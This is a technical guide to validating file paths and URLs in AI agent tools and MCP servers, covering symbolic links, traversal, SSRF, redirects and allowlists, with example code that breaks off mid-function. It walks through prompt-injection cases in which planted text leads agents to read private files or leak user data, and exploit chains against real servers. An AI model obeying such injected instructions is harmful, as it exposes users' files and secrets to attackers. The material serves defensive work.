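# Validating file paths and URLs in AI agent tools: allowlists, symbolic links, redirects and checks after name resolution

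## How a model's text becomes a file or a network connection

An AI agent is a program that lets a large language model act as well as answer questions. The model produces only text, and the program turns some of that text into operations, such as reading a file or fetching a web page. Many of these operations take a file path or a URL as a parameter. Both are names. The file system determines what a path refers to. What a URL refers to depends on the domain name system (DNS), which translates host names into network addresses, and on the server that answers. Validating a path or URL means checking that it leads only to files and hosts that the agent's operator meant to allow. Web developers have dealt with this problem for decades in form fields and query strings, but in an agent the name comes from a model, which may have taken it from text that a stranger wrote.

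### Tools, and who writes their parameters

An agent tool is a function that a language model can call by naming it and supplying its parameters. Many developers publish tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open protocol that lets an AI application discover and call tools in separate programs called MCP servers. MCP's main software kits had close to half a billion downloads a month when the protocol's current version was released in July (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

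In the Model Context Protocol architecture, the AI application is the host. It runs the conversation and creates one client to exchange messages with each server. The server runs the tools, either as a process on the user's own machine or as a remote service. For each tool, it publishes a name, a plain-language description and a schema, a formal definition of the parameters and their types. The model picks a tool from the descriptions and writes the arguments, and the client sends the tool's name and arguments to the server. A schema can require an argument to be a string, or a string of a certain shape, but it cannot determine whether the tool should open the file that the string names.

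Suppose an agent that helps maintain documentation has three tools. `read_file` and `write_file` may work only inside the directory `/srv/agent/work`, their allowed root, and `fetch_url` may retrieve pages only from the host `docs.example.org`. A user asks the agent to fetch the installation guide, compare it with a draft in the working directory and save a corrected version. The user means no harm, but the guide is a web page that other people can edit. One of them has added a sentence telling any AI assistant to read a configuration file elsewhere on the machine and copy its contents into the draft, and the model may do so.

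Prompt injection occurs when a model follows text in the material it reads as an instruction. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter's system that uses a model to score CVs, and a candidate who hides an instruction in their CV to approve it. He explains why the problem is hard to fix by comparing models with databases. A database engine can receive a query and its data separately, so that it never executes the data. A language model has no such separation, because it predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) from all the text it is given, including both the user's request and a stranger's web page. Researchers are working on detectors, on training models to rank instructions above data, and on ways of marking which text is data. David C thinks the problem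 may still never go away entirely, and he puts more emphasis on safeguards outside the model that limit what the system can do. Path and URL checks are safeguards of this kind.

An attacker therefore needs very little access. In *VIPER-MCP*, Sun, Kang and colleagues (2026) assume an attacker who only supplies text that the agent has to process, without calling a server or touching its messages. Under that assumption, they confirmed 106 previously unknown flaws in open-source MCP servers, a count that covers command injection as well as path and URL flaws.

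The server has little basis for telling a hostile argument from an innocent one, because the full conversation stays with the host by design. A path reaches `read_file` with no record of whether the user typed it, the model guessed it or a web page supplied it. The request may not have come from a model at all, since a server that a website exposes accepts requests from any client able to send them, as PortSwigger's *MCP server vulnerabilities* points out. The only safe assumption is that every parameter is untrusted. *Security Considerations for Model Context Protocol (MCP) Implementations in AI Agent Systems* (Syed, 2026) makes that assumption a requirement, but it is an Internet-Draft, a working document that the internet's standards body has not endorsed. It also goes too far in saying that MCP has no binding security requirements. The protocol's rules for tools oblige servers to "validate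 all tool inputs", though they don't specify what validating a path or a URL involves.

The same rules recommend that the client show the inputs to a tool call before sending them, and that a person be able to refuse the call. This helps people catch paths that look wrong, but does little to stop an unsafe path that looks right, because the person approving it sees only the text.

Under MCP, a server reports a failed input check as an error that the model can read, so that the model can correct itself and try again. This helps when the model has mistyped a directory name, but it also gives an attacker who has injected an instruction several attempts to get past the check. A check that stops nine out of ten bad strings is much less useful against an attacker who can try eleven. According to David C, an attacker will probably have to refine the attack, so a log of refused calls can reveal it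 early.

### From a path to an open file

Suppose the model calls `read_file` with `reports/latest/summary.txt`. The tool joins this to its allowed root and asks the operating system to open `/srv/agent/work/reports/latest/summary.txt`. Linux then resolves the path using the procedure described in the Linux man-pages' *path_resolution(7)*.

The kernel resolves a path that begins with a slash from the process's root directory. It resolves any other path from the process's current working directory, or from a directory that the program has already opened and passes along with the path. The same path can therefore lead to different files in different processes. A relative path depends on the starting directory, and even an absolute path depends on the process's root directory and mounted file systems, which can differ between processes, as they do when one runs in a container.

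The kernel walks along the path from the starting point, one component at a time. It looks up `srv` in the root directory, `agent` in `srv`, `work` in `agent`, and so on, and at each step it requires permission to search the directory it has reached. Any component may be a symbolic link, a directory entry that holds another path. The kernel then resolves the stored path and continues from there. If `latest` is a link to the neighbouring directory `2026-10`, the tool opens this month's summary, as intended. If `latest` links to `/home/maria/private` instead, the same path string makes the tool open a file in Maria's home directory. Links can lead to further links, and Linux stops resolving a path only after following 40 of them.

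The component `..` means the parent of the directory the kernel has reached, which may not be the directory written to its left. For example, suppose that in `reports/latest/../index.txt`, `latest` is a symbolic link to `/data/archive/2026-10`. The kernel follows the link, goes up one level, and opens `/data/archive/index.txt`. Simplifying the path as text would instead remove `latest/..` and give `reports/index.txt`, which is a different file. A program that checks one of these paths and opens the other has checked the wrong file.

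When an administrator mounts a file system on a directory, the directory's path refers to the top of the mounted file system instead of what was there before. A subdirectory of `/srv/agent/work` can therefore start leading to a network drive without any symbolic link.

The last component of a path follows slightly different rules. It may be missing, which is normal when `write_file` is about to create a new file. If it is a symbolic link, the result depends on the operation. On Linux, for example, `stat` reports on the file the link points to, while `lstat` reports on the link itself. A tool that inspects a path with one call and opens it with another can therefore inspect one object and open a different one.

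Path traversal means using a supplied path to reach a file outside the allowed root. MITRE's *CWE-22*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, distinguishes a relative form, which climbs out of the root with `..`, from an absolute form, which names a location elsewhere. In one of its examples, a program accepts any path beginning with `/safe_dir/` and then deletes a file outside that directory because the path contains `..` later on. MITRE places path traversal under a broader class called "Use of Incorrectly-Resolved Name or Reference". That name fits the example because the program has a correct rule about where files should be but applies it to a path it has not resolved the way the kernel will.

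### From a URL to a response

When the model calls `fetch_url` with `https://docs.example.org/install`, the tool or its HTTP library first parses the string into a scheme (`https`), a host (`docs.example.org`), possibly a port, and a path. Two parsers can interpret an unusual string differently, so the checking code may extract a different host from the one the HTTP library later contacts. Numeric addresses also cause problems. MITRE's *CWE-918* lists a product whose protection was written for IP addresses in decimal notation but did not require it, so addresses in octal or hexadecimal got past.

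A DNS lookup then turns the host name into one or more IP addresses. Whoever runs the domain chooses these addresses and can change them at any time. Even a public-looking host name can resolve to an internal address, meaning one that is loopback, private, link-local or otherwise reserved.

The library then opens a connection to one of the addresses, and the request has a definite destination only at this point. If the traffic goes through a proxy, the proxy may look up the hostname itself, in which case the address the tool obtained earlier is not used.

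Finally, the server replies, and the reply may be a redirect, which has a status code in the 300s and a `Location` header containing another URL. Many HTTP libraries follow redirects by default. The process then starts again from parsing, with a string that the model did not write and the tool's first check did not cover. An April 2026 advisory in GCVE's *CWE-918* listing, part of a public vulnerability database, describes this problem in LangChain, a popular kit for building applications on language models. A function for splitting web pages checked the first URL properly, then fetched it with redirects enabled. Redirects can also lead outside the web. MITRE's entry includes a download library that followed redirects to `file://` addresses, so a request for a web page could end up reading the local disk.

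Server-side request forgery (SSRF) means making a server send a request to a destination its operator did not intend. This can be harmful because a machine inside a company's network can reach services that a firewall hides from outsiders, and services on the machine itself that accept only local connections. Syed also lists the metadata service that cloud providers offer their customers' machines at a fixed link-local address, which on some hosts gives access credentials to any program that requests them. An agent's fetching tool normally passes the response back to the model, and an attacker can inject an instruction for the model to send it elsewhere.

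### Lists of names, and the moment between check and use

The obvious defence is to check each path or URL against a list. An allowlist permits only the destinations it names, while a denylist permits everything except those it names. The example agent has one allowlist containing a single directory for the file tools and another containing a single host for `fetch_url`. MITRE recommends an allowlist wherever the operator knows the legitimate destinations in advance. For products that must be able to contact arbitrary hosts, it falls back on a denylist of private networks and internal names. MITRE says denylists often fail, though these products may have no stronger option.

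An allowlist that checks only names can still permit access to places it was meant to block. The hostname `docs.example.org` can be on the list and resolve to an internal address, or redirect to one. The path `/srv/agent/work/reports/latest` starts with an allowed directory but can lead to Maria's home directory through a symbolic link.

Resolving a name before checking it is a great improvement, but what the name refers to can still change between the check and the operation. This is a check-to-use race, which the security literature usually calls time-of-check to time-of-use, or TOCTOU. Suppose `read_file` follows every link in `reports/latest/summary.txt`, finds that the file lies inside the allowed root, and then opens the file by passing the original path to the operating system. The kernel resolves the path again, so if another process has replaced the `latest` link in the meantime,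 the tool opens a different file from the one it approved. The same race occurs on the network when a tool looks up a host name for its check and the HTTP library looks it up again to connect. In a technique called DNS rebinding, the first lookup returns a harmless address and the second returns an internal one.

How much the race matters depends on who can change what the name refers to. For a file path, that is anyone who can alter directories along the path. An attacker can do little through an agent that can only create ordinary files with `write_file`, but an agent that can also unpack archives or run commands can make links itself. For a URL, the domain's owner can always change what the name refers to. If `fetch_url` allows only `docs.example.org`, it is exposed to whoever controls the DNS records of `example.org`, while a tool that accepts any public host is exposed to everyone who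 owns a domain.

### The confused deputy

In all these failures, a misleading path helps its author only if the tool can open something the author cannot. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an example at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its compiler was in a directory called SYSX and collected usage statistics in a file there, so the operators had given it permission to write in SYSX. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the file in SYSX that held the company's billing records. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

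Hardy then considers the string checks that the compiler might have made, and rejects each. It could refuse to write output files in other directories, but users had good reasons to put them there. It could refuse the directory name SYSX, but that name did not exist when the programmers wrote the code, and some users might have legitimate access to the directory. It could refuse the billing file by name, but then somebody would have to revise the compiler for every new sensitive file. The real fault, he argues, was that the compiler held authority from two sources, the user and the operators, and could not specify which it was using for which file. He calls such a program a confused deputy.

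The example agent's tools are in the same position as the compiler. `read_file` runs under an operating system account that can probably read many files outside `/srv/agent/work`, and `fetch_url` runs on a machine that can reach hosts that the web page's author cannot reach. If the author's text determines a tool's parameter, the author can act with that tool's authority. MITRE classes SSRF as a kind of "Unintended Proxy or Intermediary", and David C links to the same entry in his explanation of confused deputies.

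He goes further and calls language models "inherently confusable", because developers can repair an ordinary confused deputy but can only limit the damage that a model does. He passes on a simple rule that a model processing somebody's text should have no more privileges than that person. In the example, strictly following this rule would remove the agent's access to `read_file` as soon as it opened a page that outsiders can edit, and the agent could no longer do its job. Most operators will accept some exposure instead, so the tool has to provide the protection. The tool is easier to protect than the model because it is conventional code, to which developers can apply the old remedy for confused deputies.

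Hardy's remedy was the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and authorises its use. The user would give the compiler a capability for the debugging file instead of a file name. *The Confused Deputy*, a set of lecture notes from the University of Texas at Austin, describes a Unix equivalent in which a launcher with limited authority opens the debugging file and passes the open file to the compiler. A path identifies a file but grants no authority to use it, so the program that receives the path has to supply the authority. The Model Context Protocol guidance similarly calls each identifier that a server gives out to track a shopping cart or a browser session "a name, not a capability", and says authenticated servers should check the caller's rights on every call.

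An agent cannot use the capability approach throughout, because a model can only write text and cannot hold an open file. In the example, the tool turns the model's string into an object, so the tool should check the object it will use, at the moment of use. `read_file` should confirm that the file it has opened lies within the allowed root, then read from that open file without looking up the path again. `fetch_url` should approve the address the connection will actually go to, and do so again for every redirect. Checking the string beforehand is still useful, since it takes little computation and gives the model a clear error after an accidental mistake, but passing that check is not enough to allow access. Ordinary file and HTTP functions make this rule harder to follow, because most of them accept a name and look it up themselves after the caller's check has finished.

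## Deciding what to allow, and covering every tool that can reach it

Before writing any check, a developer should ask whether the tool needs to accept arbitrary paths or URLs. Suppose the documentation agent only compares drafts with three pages on `docs.example.org`. Its developer can replace `fetch_url` with `get_page`, whose one parameter must be `install`, `upgrade` or `faq`, and keep a table in the tool's code that maps each word to its full URL. The schema lists the three values, and the server rejects any other. An injected instruction can still make the model fetch the wrong one of the three pages, but it cannot introduce a new host, which removes most of the risk from hostile strings. The same approach works for files. For example, a tool that takes a month and finds that month's report doesn't need a path from the model.

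An identifier determines where a request goes, but the tool must still check whether the caller may access the resource there. If a server handles many customers and `get_invoice` takes an invoice number, an injected instruction can supply the number of another customer's invoice. According to slides from MCP DevSummit Mumbai, a developers' conference, every tool that takes a resource identifier should therefore check authorisation for each object, and servers should discard any identity that the client writes into the request.

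Nobody knows in advance which pages a research assistant will need, so its operator has to choose a wider policy than a fixed table.

### Four policies for URLs

A tool that fetches URLs can send private data to an attacker as well as reach internal addresses, because the URL it requests can contain that data. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that websites commonly log the URLs that visitors request. If an attacker gets an agent to request a URL on the attacker's site with a private detail added to the end, the detail appears in the attacker's log. The user may see nothing, since the agent can make the request in the background while loading an image. Security researchers call this data exfiltration. A policy that prevents either exfiltration or access to internal addresses may do little to prevent the other.

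| Policy | What the model can request | Internal addresses | Data leaving in a URL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed identifiers | The URLs in the operator's table | Exposed only if a listed host misbehaves | The model can signal only by its choice among a few known URLs |
| Host allowlist | Any URL on a listed host | Exposed if a listed host resolves or redirects to one | Data can go to listed hosts only |
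| URLs already seen | Exact URLs from the conversation, search results or a public index | Exposed unless the tool also checks addresses, since a page can contain an internal URL | The model cannot compose a URL, but it can still choose between links |
| Any public address | Any URL on a public host | Protected only by the check on the address at connection | No protection |

A host allowlist suits an agent with a fixed task, such as the documentation agent. The operator has to know which hosts each entry covers. In the filter that Anthropic's *Web fetch tool* describes, listing `example.com` also allows `docs.example.com` and every other subdomain, so the operator is trusting anyone who can create subdomains there. OpenAI decided against relying on such a list for ChatGPT, partly because trusted sites can redirect elsewhere and partly because a strict list produces so many warnings that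 people learn to click through them. The second reason matters little for an agent that needs only one host.

Anthropic and OpenAI both use versions of the third policy. Anthropic's fetch tool accepts only URLs already in the conversation. According to Anthropic's current documentation (*網頁擷取工具*, the Chinese edition), these can come from the user's messages, the results of tools that the developer runs, or earlier searches and fetches. The tool rejects a URL that appears only in the model's output. It also rejects private addresses, and URLs that seem to contain a password or key unless the user or the operator's system prompt supplied it.

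How strict this rule is depends on which sources of URLs it accepts. When the tool was new, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) liked the idea of fetching only URLs from the user's own prompts and was disappointed to find that tool results counted too. Some tools repeat what the model gives them, so if the model writes a URL into a program that prints it, the URL comes back as a tool result and can be fetched. Anthropic documents this problem and offers a setting, `url_sources`, for excluding particular tools. Its "only" form lists the tools that count, and its "except" form lists those that don't. A tool added later counts automatically under "except" but not under "only".

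Links inside fetched pages caused a more serious leak. Willison (2026) describes how Ayush Paul built a website with instructions for Claude to find its user's profile by following links one letter at a time. Claude chose only from links the site supplied and never composed a URL, but its choices, recorded in the site's log, spelled out the user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic said it had already found the problem internally, and it stopped the chat product from following links found in fetched pages. The developer documentation still lists earlier fetch results among the default sources, so a developer who wants the stricter rule can set `server_tool_results` to accept only web search.

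OpenAI's version uses a list of URLs compiled independently of the conversation. A crawler with no access to users' data records URLs from the public web, and an agent may automatically load a URL only if it exactly matches one on record. Otherwise the agent has to try another site, or the user sees a warning and decides whether to continue. If a site has asked OpenAI not to catalogue it, ChatGPT asks the user to confirm every link to that site, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT generated links*. The reasoning is that a URL that existed before the conversation is much less likely to contain anything private from it. In principle, an attacker could still publish a set of pages, wait for the crawler to record them, and learn something from which ones the agent opens. OpenAI claims only to prevent quiet leaks through the URL itself, and says the policy does not make a page's content trustworthy.

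An MCP server does not receive the conversation, so a developer who wants to copy the conversation rule has to put it in the AI application, which can apply it before passing the call to the server. The server can add its own host allowlist and address check.

Some agents, such as those that do open-ended research, have to accept any public address. Anthropic warns against enabling its fetch tool where the model handles untrusted text alongside sensitive data, even with the conversation rule. It suggests turning the tool off, capping the number of fetches or restricting the domains. The warning applies more strongly without the conversation rule. An operator who allows any public address should keep private files and messages out of the same agent.

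### Choosing what the file tools may read and write

For files, the equivalent choice is the allowed root, which should be the smallest directory that holds what the task needs. A home directory is a poor choice because it holds login keys, browser data and program settings alongside the user's documents. A dedicated directory such as `/srv/agent/work` starts empty, so it contains only files that somebody put there for the agent.

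Reading and writing should have separate roots because a tool that reads too widely discloses information, while one with too much write access can change what other programs do. The documentation agent needs to read everything in `/srv/agent/work` but saves only corrected drafts, so its operator could restrict `write_file` to `/srv/agent/work/drafts` without making the agent less useful.

Some files need protection from writing even inside the root, because other programs run commands specified in them. Git, the program most developers use to record versions of their code, stores the settings for each repository (a project's files and history) in the file `.git/config`. Those settings can define a filter, a shell command that Git runs on a file when somebody adds it to the next commit or checks it out. Cyata's *How We Found Code Execution in Anthropic’s Official Git MCP Server* describes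 how the security company's researchers tried to turn file writing into code execution. They first considered hooks, scripts that Git runs at set moments, but a hook needs execute permission, which the file-writing tools did not set. A filter needs no such permission. Refusing to create executable files is therefore not enough, since an ordinary text file can also make another program run commands.

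Shell startup files belong in the same category, along with lists of keys permitted to log in, build scripts, editor settings and the file that lists the MCP servers an AI application starts. A denylist of these files would be hard to complete because every newly installed program can add another. Picking a write root where no program looks for settings, and accepting only the file types the task requires, such as `.md` for drafts, is easier. The tool should also refuse the name `.git` at every level, even where no repository exists yet, because writing a suitable `.git` directory can create one.

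A coding agent cannot follow this advice completely, because its job is to edit build scripts and tests that somebody will later run. Its operator can still protect `.git` and the editor's settings, but has to rely on limiting the environment where the agent's code runs.

### What an allowlist leaves open

A containment check allows every file inside the root, including those that hold secrets. Project directories often contain a `.env` file with passwords, and `.git/config` sometimes includes an access token in the address of a remote repository. If `read_file` passes such a file to the model, any tool that sends data out can then leak the secret. The best remedy is to keep secrets out of the root. Blocking well-known file names helps if somebody forgets, but it does not protect a password pasted into meeting notes.

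Host allowlists have a similar weakness, because a host name does not determine who receives the data. Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate* reports an example from October 2025 in Claude's Code Interpreter, a sandbox where the model runs code. Under the default setting, "Package managers only", the sandbox could contact a short list of approved domains. The list included Anthropic's API, where every customer can upload files to their own account. An injected instruction could make code in the sandbox log in with the attacker's key and upload the user's data to the attacker's account, while sending requests only to an approved host. Anthropic closed the report within an hour as out of scope, then confirmed five days later that flaws of this kind are in scope. Embrace The Red suggests that the sandbox should allow communication only with the logged-in user's account.

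The same problem can arise with code-hosting sites, cloud storage and any other service that many customers share. Before adding a host to the allowlist, the operator should find out whether an outsider could read what the agent sends there. If so, the tool can limit what it sends. `fetch_url` only needs to retrieve pages, so it can refuse all uploads and any header or key that the model supplies. This would have blocked the upload in the Code Interpreter case, though a tool that runs arbitrary code cannot enforce this limit from inside that code.

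Credentials that the tool holds need a rule too. The MCP DevSummit slides describe a tool that attached a stored secret to a request and sent it wherever the caller asked. The secret never appeared in any reply to the model, but the attacker obtained it by choosing the destination. The slides recommend tying each credential to its intended destinations, so that the tool never attaches it to a request that goes elsewhere.

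### Routes that never reached the check

A policy takes effect only in the code that enforces it. In each of four recent cases, the developers had set a limit, but part of the program could reach a file or host without checking that limit.

The first concerns `mcp-server-git`, Anthropic's official MCP server for Git. An operator could start it with a `--repository` flag naming the one repository it should use. Each tool call also carried a `repo_path` parameter, and Cyata found that the server never compared the two, so the model could name any repository the server process could reach (CVE-2025-68145). The `git_init` tool, which creates repositories, accepted any directory (CVE-2025-68143), whereas the other tools required an existing repository, as GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Mcp-Server-Git package* notes. An attacker could use `git_init` to turn a private directory into a repository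 and then read its files through the other tools.

The third flaw (CVE-2025-68144) was in `git_diff` and `git_checkout`, which passed an argument directly to Git's command line. The argument was supposed to name a version of the code, but if it began with a dash, Git interpreted it as an option. One option for `git_diff` writes the output to a file the caller chooses, so a parameter that did not look like a path could overwrite any file the server had permission to write.

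Cyata obtained code execution by combining this Git server with another that could write files, such as Anthropic's Filesystem server. The attacker would create a repository with `git_init`, use the second server to write a filter into its `.git/config`, and have the Git server add a file. Git would then run the filter's command. The write to `.git/config` could be inside the directory that the Filesystem server was allowed to change. Correct containment checks in both servers would not rule out this attack, because the attacker could use an existing repository inside a writable root in the same way.

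Anthropic initially marked Cyata's June 2025 report as informative, then reopened it after a second report that included code execution. According to GitLab, Anthropic removed `git_init` in version 2025.9.25. Version 2025.12.18 resolves both the configured repository and the requested path before comparing them, and refuses arguments that begin with a dash or do not name a valid Git revision. The path check covered the parameter that names the repository but not the separate list of files passed to `git_add`, so `git_add` accepted relative paths leading out of the repository until version 2026.1.14.

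Cyata's chief executive, Shahar Tal, told The Hacker News that this is the Git server "developers are expected to copy", so its flaws may remain in other people's code. Copying can also introduce a flaw that the original lacked. *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a documentation-search server in JPMorgan Chase's open-source repository, based on the account of Syed Anas Mohiuddin, the researcher who found the problem. The server had two tools that fetched content. One checked the domain against an allowlist, but the other fetched any URL it received. JPMorgan had adapted the component from an Amazon Web Services project that never fetched the caller's URL. Mohiuddin, who rates the finding as medium severity, says JPMorgan confirmed it and deployed a fix.

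FastGPT, a platform for building AI agents, lets users enter the address of an MCP server for their agents to use. It rejected internal addresses when users previewed or directly ran a server's tools, but not when they created or updated a saved set of tools. Workflows later connected to the saved address without checking it. The US National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2026-44284 Detail* (2026) lists the flaw as requiring an account with permission to manage these sets of tools. The repaired version, 4.14.17, checks an address before saving it and again before connecting, according to PolicyLayer's *FastGPT Stored MCP Tool URL SSRF*. The first check gives the user an immediate error, and the second protects the network if the address that the host name resolves to has since changed.

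ToolHive's flaw could be exploited without a tool call. ToolHive runs MCP servers in isolated containers because it treats every server as untrusted. When it connects to a remote server that requires a login, it first requests login instructions, and the server can respond with the URL of a page that contains them. ToolHive fetched that URL from its own process, outside any container. The project already had one function that rejected internal addresses in a configured URL and another that recognised private IP addresses, but the code that fetched the instructions called neither, as Miggo's *Security Advisory* explains. That code required HTTPS for the first URL but then followed redirects to any address. A malicious server could therefore make ToolHive send requests to services inside the user's network.

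An automated scanner had flagged these requests, but the developers had suppressed the warnings with comments saying that the URL came from internal configuration or from the MCP server's own endpoint. This was wrong for the instructions page, because the remote server supplied its URL. The project's code for registering ToolHive with a login service already refused redirects, so somebody on the team understood the danger. Miggo rates the flaw as high severity, while GitLab's *CVE-2026-58196* (2026) gives it 4.7 out of 10. The damage depends heavily on the machine. An older version of Amazon's metadata service returns credentials in response to a plain request, but the newer version and Google's equivalent require more than a redirected request can provide. Version 0.31.0 contains the fix.

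### One function for files and one for fetching

JPMorgan, FastGPT and ToolHive all had a check that could have stopped the request, but the code didn't call it. If they had added more checks like these, developers could have forgotten to call those too. The program should have one function that opens files and one that fetches URLs, each with the policy inside it, and tools should have no other way to do either.

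What these functions return is important. ToolHive's private-address function answered a yes-or-no question, and the developer of each request had to remember to ask it. A shared function should return the open file or the server's response, so that a tool cannot obtain the content without going through the check:

```python
# The check is optional: another tool can call open() without it.
if is_allowed(path):
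    text = open(path).read()

# The check and the file come together.
with open_in_root(path, mode="read") as file:
    text = file.read()
```

The second form also lets the function check the file it has actually opened. Miggo's suggested fix for ToolHive applies the same principle to network requests. It puts the existing private-address check into the code that opens connections for discovery requests and adds a rule for redirects, so that both apply to each of these requests.

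Developers can enforce the arrangement with an automated rule that fails the build when any other part of the program calls the language's ordinary file or HTTP functions. ToolHive's suppressed warnings are a reason to review the inevitable exceptions carefully. Each exception should name the person or system that controls the path or URL, and a reviewer should trace that value back to its origin before accepting the exception. The review should cover values from saved settings and remote servers as well as parameters written by a model.

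The two functions cannot check files that another program opens or URLs that it fetches. When a tool runs Git, Git opens the files itself, and a PDF converter or web browser may fetch images that the tool never requested. The tool should build the other program's arguments from checked values, reject any value that the program could interpret as a command-line option, and turn off features that load further files or pages. The operating system and the network must also limit what the program can reach.

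One server's functions cannot control another server's either. A Git server's developer does not know which file server a user will install beside it, so the operator who combines them has to compare their permissions. Cyata recommends auditing which MCP servers run together. In practice, this means checking, for each directory that one tool can write to, whether any other tool, or any program it starts, reads commands or settings from there.

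## Checking that a path lies inside the allowed root

Before `open_in_root` opens anything, it must find where the path leads and compare that location with `/srv/agent/work`. The comparison takes one line of code, but finding the location is harder because a path can pass through symbolic links, and Windows and macOS accept several spellings of the same name.

### Functions that work on text and functions that consult the disk

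Lexical normalisation edits a path as text, removing `.` and doubled slashes and cancelling each `..` against the name before it. Canonical resolution uses the file system to follow every symbolic link and returns an absolute path without links, called the canonical path. A containment check needs the canonical path because symbolic links are stored on disk and cannot be identified from the path string.

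Checking only the text of a path is reasonable when the file system has no symbolic links. LangChain's *validate_path* documents a function for virtual file systems, which a program can keep in memory or in a database. The function normalizes the path, rejects `../etc/passwd` and Windows drive letters, and can require a prefix such as `/data/`. On a real disk, the same check would not detect symbolic links.

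You can't reliably tell from a standard function's name whether it follows symbolic links. Python's `Path.resolve` follows them on disk, while Node's `path.resolve` only manipulates the path as text.

| | Text only | Consults the disk |
|---|---|---|
| Python | `os.path.join`, `os.path.normpath`, `os.path.abspath`, `os.path.commonpath`, `Path.is_relative_to` | `os.path.realpath`, `Path.resolve`, `os.path.samefile` |
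| Node | `path.join`, `path.normalize`, `path.resolve`, `path.relative` | `fs.realpath` |

Python's `is_relative_to` is the right function for the comparison, provided both paths are already canonical. It compares whole path components, so `work_old` does not match `work`. But it does not resolve `..`, so `Path("/srv/agent/work/../secrets").is_relative_to("/srv/agent/work")` returns `True`.

### The steps, and why their order matters

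1. If the tool's interface defines the path as percent-encoded, decode it once.
2. Refuse null bytes and any form of path that the tool does not need.
3. Join the path to the allowed root.
4. Resolve the result to its canonical path.
5. Compare it with the canonical path of the root, component by component.
6. Refuse if any step fails. Otherwise, open the canonical path and not the original string.

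The `safe_join` function in the official Python SDK for MCP performs steps 2 to 5 and returns the resolved path. Its source code is in Model Context Protocol's *path_security*.

**Decoding.** A path in a tool's parameters is normally plain text, and `%` is a legal character in a file name, so most file tools should not decode paths at all. However, MCP servers can also offer files as resources, which clients request by URI, and a path taken from a URI may be encoded. The server has to decode such a path before it checks for null bytes and absolute paths, because `%00` decodes to a null byte and `%2Fetc` to an absolute path. It also has to decode the path only once. `%252e%252e` decodes to `%2e%2e`, an odd but harmless file name, but if a later function decodes it again after the check, it becomes `..`. Any other step that rewrites the path, such as expanding `~` to the user's home directory,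 also has to happen before the checks and only once.

`safe_join` rejects paths that contain a null byte. C functions treat a null byte as the end of a string, so a tool that accepts only `.md` files could approve a path ending in `.md`, and a C library could then open the shorter name before the null byte. Python and Node also reject such paths when they open a file, but `safe_join` rejects them earlier so that the caller gets a clear error.

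Absolute paths are dangerous because joining one to the root can discard the root. In Python, joining `/srv/agent/work` and `/etc/passwd` gives `/etc/passwd` without an error. Node's `path.resolve` does the same, while `path.join` gives `/srv/agent/work/etc/passwd`. A tool can accept absolute paths that lie inside the root if it resolves and compares them like any others, but refusing all absolute paths is simpler.

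The simplest policy is to refuse `..`, which the documentation agent never needs. Removing `latest/..` from a path as text can give a different location from following the symbolic link `latest` and then moving to the parent directory, and refusing `..` avoids this discrepancy. The test should look for `..` as a whole component, because `1.0..2.0` is a valid file name. A tool that must accept `..` should leave it for the operating system to resolve. This rules out Node's `path.join`, which resolves `..` as text first.

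A tool should join a relative path to the allowed root, whatever directory the process is running in. In August 2025 a user of the reference Filesystem server, stefanpolenz-neurawork, reported in *filesystem* that Claude's first call nearly always failed. The server was resolving relative paths against its own working directory, `C:\Windows\system32` on that machine, and then rejecting them for being outside the root. Nothing leaked, but the report's proposed fix tested each path with a plain `startsWith`, which would have brought back a flaw the server's developers had fixed a month earlier.

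**Resolving before comparing.** NVD's *CVE-2025-67366 Detail* describes another filesystem server, `@sylphxltd/filesystem-mcp`, which in version 0.5.8 checked the path before resolving links. Node's `readFile` then followed links automatically, so a link inside the allowed directory could give access to files outside it.

The root needs to be resolved too. On a Mac, `/tmp` is a symbolic link to `/private/tmp`, so a tool with `/tmp/work` as its root would refuse every file if it compared canonical paths with the unresolved root.

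### Seven paths and three checks

The table shows the results of three checks on seven paths, where `reports/latest` is a link to `/home/maria/private`. The first check looks for a `..` that climbs above the starting point, as `contains_path_traversal` does in the MCP kit. The second joins the path to the root with Python's functions, normalises it as text and tests whether the result starts with the string `/srv/agent/work`. The third follows the procedure above.

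| Path from the model | Look for `..` | Normalise and compare characters | Resolve and compare components |
|---|---|---|---|
| `../../../etc/passwd` | Refused | Refused | Refused |
| `/etc/passwd` | **Accepted** | Refused | Refused |
| `../work_old/notes.md` | Refused | **Accepted** | Refused |
| `%2e%2e/%2e%2e/%2e%2e/etc/passwd` | Accepted | Accepted | "Not found" as plain text; refused if the tool decodes first |
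| `drafts/new.md`, not yet created | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted for writing if `drafts` is inside the root |
| `reports/latest/summary.txt` | **Accepted** | **Accepted** | Refused |
| `reports/latest/../index.txt` | **Accepted** | **Accepted** | Refused |

The bold entries are mistakes that allow access to a file outside the root. A developer could run both text checks and refuse any path that either one refuses. That would stop `/etc/passwd` and `../work_old/notes.md`, but not the two paths through `latest`, which no further check on the string can stop. The last path in the table leads to `/home/maria/index.txt`.

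The text checks accept the encoded path because it contains no literal `..`. This is harmless if the tool then looks for a directory named `%2e%2e`, but the path escapes the allowed root if anything decodes the string later.

### The check in Python and Node

Both examples are for Linux and macOS and expect a plain-text path:

```python
from pathlib import Path

class PathRefused(Exception):
    pass

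ROOT = Path("/srv/agent/work").resolve(strict=True)

def locate(text: str, new_file: bool = False) -> Path:
    wanted = Path(text)
    if not text or "\0" in text or wanted.anchor or ".." in wanted.parts:
        raise PathRefused("expected a plain path relative to the root")
    if new_file:
        target = (ROOT / wanted.parent).resolve(strict=True) / wanted.name
    else:
        target = (ROOT / wanted).resolve(strict=True)
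    if not target.is_relative_to(ROOT):
        raise PathRefused("outside the allowed root")
    return target
```

```js
import { realpath } from "node:fs/promises";
import path from "node:path";

const ROOT = await realpath("/srv/agent/work");

async function locate(text, newFile = false) {
  if (!text || text.includes("\0") || path.isAbsolute(text) ||
      text.split(/[\\/]/).includes("..")) {
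    throw new Error("expected a plain path relative to the root");
  }
  const joined = path.join(ROOT, text);
  const target = newFile
    ? path.join(await realpath(path.dirname(joined)), path.basename(joined))
    : await realpath(joined);
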